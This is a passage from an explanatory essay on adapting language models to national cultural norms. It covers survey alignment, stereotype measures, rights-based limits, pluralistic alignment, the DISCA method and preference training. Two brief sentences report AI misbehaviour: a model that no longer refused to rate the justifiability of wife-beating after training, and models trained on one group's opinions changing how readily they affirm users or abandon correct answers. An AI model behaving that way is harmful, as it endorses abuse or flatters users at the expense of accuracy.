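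Some of these answers may also depend on the interviewer's sex, a possibility that *Measuring Support for Women's Political Leadership* examines. The World Values Survey has never systematically recorded the interviewer's sex, so researchers cannot check this in its data. Opinions can also change direction. Support for women's leadership had been rising across the region, but Arab Barometer reported growing support for patriarchal norms in its 2023–24 surveys.

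### Religious opinion in Asia

Religion was the most divisive topic in the Singapore study. A model can misrepresent it by getting a nation's overall opinion wrong or by repeating prejudices about particular groups. Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026) tested for both in *Mind the Gap*. They compared models with Pew Research Center surveys of twelve Asian countries and territories, using a score based on earth mover's distance where 100% is a perfect match.

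GPT-4o-mini scored 90.2% on questions that mentioned religion and 95.2% on other questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 89.9% and 94.6%. Shankar and colleagues' own breakdown by subject does not support their conclusion that models represent the public worse on religion than on anything else, because GPT-4o-mini scored lower (88.8%) on questions about demographic matters such as age and income. Measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, GPT-4o-mini was about as close to the public on religion as on other subjects, and Gemini was slightly closer on religion.

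Their evidence about minorities comes from a separate test of stereotypes about Indian religious groups. GPT-4o-mini chose which of two scenarios was more plausible. The researchers used its choices to give each group two chess-style ratings, one for positive scenarios and one for negative ones. They subtracted the positive rating from the negative one, so a score above zero means the model found negative scenarios about the group relatively more plausible.

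| Group | Negative minus positive rating |
|---|---|
| Shia Muslims | +28.9 |
| Sunni Muslims | +23.3 |
| Jains | +16.8 |
| Parsis | +16.5 |
| Christians | −5.0 |
| Sikhs | −9.3 |
| Sufis | −10.1 |
| Hindus | −13.0 |

Hindus, the majority, had the most favourable score. Minority status cannot fully explain the differences, because the model also favoured positive descriptions of Sikhs and Christians, who are minorities. The differences are modest. On the usual chess scale, a player rated 29 points above an opponent would win about 54% of the time.

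A model's national score could improve without any benefit to the groups at the top of the table. When Shankar and colleagues asked Gemma 3 their questions in Sinhala instead of English, its divergence from Sri Lankan opinion fell from 0.47 to 0.32. But Sinhala is the language of Sri Lanka's majority, and a model could get closer to the national figures by matching that majority's views more accurately without representing Tamils any better.

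### The case against national labels

The main moral objection to country labels is that they present the views of the powerful as a country's culture. If a developer uses survey answers, the most common view in Jordan becomes "the Jordanian view", and people who reject it seem less Jordanian. If the developer uses laws, textbooks or official guidance, the label represents the views of the authorities, who may not have majority support.

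Under Jordan's nationality law, for example, a Jordanian woman married to a foreigner cannot pass her citizenship on to her children, but 76% of the Jordanians in Alhameedyeen's analysis thought she should be able to. A model trained on Jordan's laws and one trained on its surveys would therefore give opposite answers, and both could be labeled "Jordan".

The political theorist Susan Moller Okin made a similar argument about group rights in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999). She argued that when a state defers to a cultural group, it usually hears from the group's leaders, who are mostly older men, and that controlling women is a main aim of many cultures. Agreement among women does not fully answer her, because she thought older women often help enforce the rules that younger women live under. On this view, most Iraqi women's preference for male leaders is not a good reason to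 tell a young Iraqi woman that her culture prefers them.

A widely used model could also strengthen the opinions it repeats. If Jordanian pupils, journalists and job applicants all hear from it that Jordanians prefer male leaders, the minority who disagree may become less willing to say so. None of the studies here has tested this.

### In defence of national norms

One reply is that the people of a country have a claim to live by their own norms, and that a company in California has no right to correct them. Michael Walzer made an influential version of this argument in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). He argued that a society is just when it follows its members' shared understandings, but that when members disagree, justice requires the society to be faithful to the disagreement and to provide institutions where people can express it. Using a single survey answer for a whole country hides the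 disagreement and gives people no way to express it. Jordanians can also take part, however imperfectly, in elections and public argument, but they had no vote on the contents of CultureLLM.

A stronger reply is that a model's answers also favor one side when no national label is used. A model that rejects the statement about male leaders matches the view of about a third of Jordanians and not the other two-thirds, and the only reason may be a foreign developer's data. Removing the label would leave such defaults in place. This makes it hard to defend the unadapted model as neutral, but it does not show that the national majority's view is the right replacement, since either could be wrong for the person asking.

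The most convincing reply is that many tasks require knowledge of local conventions. Someone writing to a Jordanian ministry needs the correct form of address, whatever they think of hierarchy. A campaign manager for a woman running for office in Iraq needs to know that 69% of the public think men are better leaders. In these cases the model describes a norm or helps the user deal with it, and the user doesn't have to accept it. This reply covers a large share of everyday requests, but it doesn't justify a model stating the norm as its own advice.

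### Basic rights as a limit

A common compromise is to let developers adapt a model to local norms as long as its answers do not help to deny anyone a basic right. Without such a limit, nothing prevents training on common answers from changing how a model responds to questions about basic rights. In the Singapore study, for example, one model no longer refused to rate how justifiable wife-beating is after this training.

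Developers can base the limit on international treaties rather than their own opinions. The United Nations convention on discrimination against women, adopted in 1979, guarantees women the right to vote, stand for election and hold public office on equal terms with men. Iraq joined it in 1986 and Jordan in 1992, and neither entered a reservation (a formal exception) to the article on these rights.

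This limit rules out little on the question about political leaders. Believing that men lead better does not violate anyone's rights, so a model could report the belief, explain it or help someone argue for it. It could not help an election official find an excuse to reject women's candidacies. The civics lesson would have to tell pupils that women may stand for office, but that right does not determine how the lesson should present the opinion that women make worse leaders.

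Critics have long argued that the list of rights is a cultural product. In 1947, the American Anthropological Association warned that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations was then drafting, might express only the values of Western Europe and America. The legal scholar Abdullahi An-Na'im, who edited *Human Rights in Cross-Cultural Perspectives* (1992), supports universal rights but argues that they will have little force unless people find grounds for them within their own traditions. If he is right, a model may persuade a religious user less by quoting a treaty than by explaining how scholars of their religion have defended the same right.

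Governments can also opt out of parts of treaties, which brings back the problem of authority. Jordan entered a reservation on equal rights over children's nationality, the issue on which three-quarters of the public sided with women. A developer who followed Jordan's treaty commitments exactly would be siding with the government against most citizens, while one who ignored the reservation would be overruling a state, though with public support in this case. Someone therefore still has to interpret a limit based on rights, and at present that is usually a private company.

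### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) sets out three ways for a model to deal with conflicting values. Suppose a student in Amman asks a model whether men make better political leaders. An "Overton" model, named after the Overton window (the range of opinions that a society finds acceptable), would present the range of reasonable answers. A "steerable" model would follow a perspective that someone selects, and a "distributional" model would give each answer as often as a population does.

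An Overton answer might report that about two-thirds of Jordanians agreed in 2022 and a third did not, and then explain the reasons on each side. The student would see both views, but the model or its developer still has to decide which views are reasonable and how much space to give them. The question is also partly factual. Researchers can study whether women govern worse, and the number of people who believe it is not evidence that it is true, so a good answer would have to separate the opinion figures from the evidence about performance. This approach also works only if the output has room for several views, so it would not help a party that wants a ranked shortlist of candidates.

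Steering lets the student ask for the case a conservative religious scholar would make, the case a Jordanian feminist would make, or both. This respects her choice better than a country label, which she never chose. Steering protects her less well if someone else chooses the perspective. A ministry that buys a model for its schools could set the perspective for every pupil, and the system would still count as steerable.

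Models may also exaggerate a perspective they are asked to take. Dao-Sy and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which personas changed models' moral decisions substantially more than the same traits change people's, and political personas had the largest effect. A student who asks for a conservative view may therefore get a more extreme view than most Jordanian conservatives hold.

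A distributional model would tell 66% of students that men lead better and 34% that they do not. Two students who asked separately would get opposite answers

2 × 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.45,

or 45% of the time. This suits a simulated survey better than a conversation. The developer also has to choose the population. Using all Moroccans would give nearly equal numbers of the two answers, but using only Moroccan women would give a clear majority for "disagree".

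When a student is asking for herself, the range of views seems the best starting point, and she can then ask for more depth on one perspective. None of the three approaches settles what goes into a shared lesson. People who can be held responsible for the decision, such as a school board, have to decide that, and a model can at most help them see who would object.

### Using disagreement as a warning

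A model could also treat disagreement as a reason for caution. Dao-Sy and colleagues built their persona method, DISCA (Disagreement-Informed Steering for Cultural Alignment), on this idea. For each of their car-crash dilemmas, DISCA measures how strongly the model favours one option over the other, which they call the gap.

1. The model answers once with an ordinary prompt and once as each of four personas: a young, a middle-aged and an older person from the country, and a summary of the whole population.
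2. The average of the four gaps becomes the main target. The method moves back towards the ordinary answer if the search in the next step gives unreliable results.
3. The program searches near the average for a compromise that no persona strongly opposes. It counts a loss to one persona more heavily than an equal gain to another.
4. It runs this search twice. If the results differ, it keeps less of the compromise. The share it keeps is r = e^(−V/0.04), where V is the squared difference between the two results. A difference of 0.1 keeps 78% of the adjustment and a difference of 0.4 keeps 2%.
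5. After the first 50 dilemmas for a country, it also begins to pull each decision towards a running average of its earlier decisions for that country.

The reasoning behind the method comes from statistics. Suppose each persona's gap is the country's true gap plus random error. The best share of the average correction to apply is then

γ = Δ² / (Δ² + τ²/N)

Here Δ is the change the model really needs, τ² is the variance among the personas, and N is their number. With four personas and a needed change of 1, γ is 0.8 when the variance is 1 and 0.5 when it is 4. The model should therefore move less when the personas disagree more. The formula is only a guide to the design, because nobody knows Δ in advance.

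Dao-Sy and colleagues tested seven models on 20 countries and measured how far their decisions were from those of real people. The distance fell by 10% to 24% for six models and by 3% for the smallest. For Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, it fell from 0.454 to 0.346. Describing the country's values in a single prompt barely reduced the distance (to 0.452), while a prompt that combined several personas produced most of the reduction (to 0.364).

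However, disagreement contributed almost nothing to these gains. The researchers recorded every step, so they could recalculate the results with parts of the method switched off. The average of the personas and the running average for the country produced most of the improvement. The compromise that disagreement controls was typically at most about 1% of the size of the personas' average gap, and removing it made the results slightly better for all seven models. In a separate comparison on two Qwen models, simply averaging the personas worked slightly better than the full method when both used the running average. The unadapted model also did not make its largest errors on the dilemmas where the personas disagreed.

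The personas may be a poor source of disagreement because they differ only in age and the same model plays all of them. In Morocco, the sharpest division on the question about political leaders is between men and women, so personas from three age groups could all agree and the division would go unnoticed. The search for a compromise also did not protect every persona, since its internal score was negative for at least one of them in just over half of the dilemmas.

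DISCA also ends with one decision, and its success depends on how close that decision is to a national average, so it is a cautious way of following the majority. Dao-Sy and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with a population doesn't show that its preferences should govern a decision. They advise developers to use a person's own stated preferences where possible, and to treat strong disagreement as a reason for a model to decline or pass the decision to a human. Declining or passing on the decision would use disagreement more directly than the method they tested.

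### Learning from individuals

Preference data can record disagreements that national averages remove, if the developer keeps track of who preferred what. PRISM, published by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues in 2024, is an early example. About 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 models and rated their replies. Some conversations could be about anything, while others were about values or controversial issues. PRISM links each rating to the rater's background and stated values, so researchers can compare people instead of pooling them. But it has an average of only 20 people per country, far too few to show how Jordanians or Iraqis disagree among themselves.

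Pooling the ratings would turn disagreement into near certainty. Suppose Jordanian raters choose between an answer that favours male leaders and one that does not, and split 66 to 34, as in the 2022 survey. If p is the majority's share, the DPO loss is lowest when

σ(βr) = p, or r = ln(p / (1 − p)) / β

Here r is how much training has favoured the majority's answer, and β is a constant in the DPO formula, which Imai and colleagues set to the common value of 0.1. This gives r = 6.6, so training multiplies the odds of the majority's answer over the other by e^6.6, or roughly 760. A model that started with no preference would then choose the majority's answer more than 99% of the time. Developers usually stop training before this point, but a two-to-one split among raters still pushes the model towards giving only one side.

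Ratings can also hide disagreement when the replies being rated are too similar. If a model writes four replies and all of them reject the idea that men lead better, a rater who accepts it can only pick the best-written one, and the data will show agreement that doesn't exist. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Lily Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied far more than the replies of 21 leading models. They therefore had a model write replies that expressed different values, and used these to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of nearly 200,000 comparisons in several languages.

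This shows where people disagree, but developers can easily lose that information when they use the data. For example, Imai and colleagues trained only on the English part of Community Alignment, which leaves out the people who chose to answer in other languages.

A developer could avoid pooling preferences by learning each user's separately. The student in Amman would then get answers closer to her own views than any label could provide. But she might also hear less from people who disagree with her, and models trained on one group's opinions have already changed in how readily they affirm a user or give up a correct answer. Personal training also cannot produce the school's lesson, because each pupil and parent would have a different model.

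### What developers' rules require

Some developers publish rules for how their models should handle contested questions. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* says models should answer moral questions by giving context, including laws, social norms and different cultural perspectives, and should generally not take a stance. The exception is violations of fundamental human rights, which a model should clearly call wrong. When a subject has several points of view, the model should present the significant ones, weighting each by how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it.

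Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, compares Claude to a judge or civil servant who serves people across deep divisions. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer its own opinion. The constitution also warns against false balance where the evidence is clear, and against reducing the world's diversity.

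Both documents are closest to the Overton approach, and OpenAI's also includes a limit based on rights. Neither makes a country's majority view the default answer for users who live there. But a proportional answer depends on whose acceptance is counted. On male leadership, the proportions in Jordan and those among Moroccan women would favour opposite sides. A model also has to decide whether the student's question is about values, evidence or equal rights, and the rules call for a different kind of answer for each.
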